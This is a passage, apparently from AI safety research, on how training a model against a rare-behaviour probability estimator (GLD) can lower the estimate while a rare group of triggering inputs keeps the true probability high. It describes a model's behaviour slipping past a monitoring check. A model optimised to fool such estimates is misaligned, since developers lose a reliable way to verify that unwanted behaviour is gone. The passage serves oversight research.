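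The main risk is that training against the estimate may lower it without lowering the true probability. In the earlier example, where the sample misses a one-in-a-million group of winning inputs, GLD estimates a probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. If training moves the average gap on ordinary inputs from −6 to −7.2, the estimate falls to 10⁻⁹, but the unusual group may be unaffected, leaving the true probability at 10⁻⁶ or more. Training would tend to produce changes like this whenever they were easier than removing the behaviour. An estimator that is accurate on existing models could therefore become unreliable on a model trained against it, so developers would need a separate way to check that the probability had fallen.
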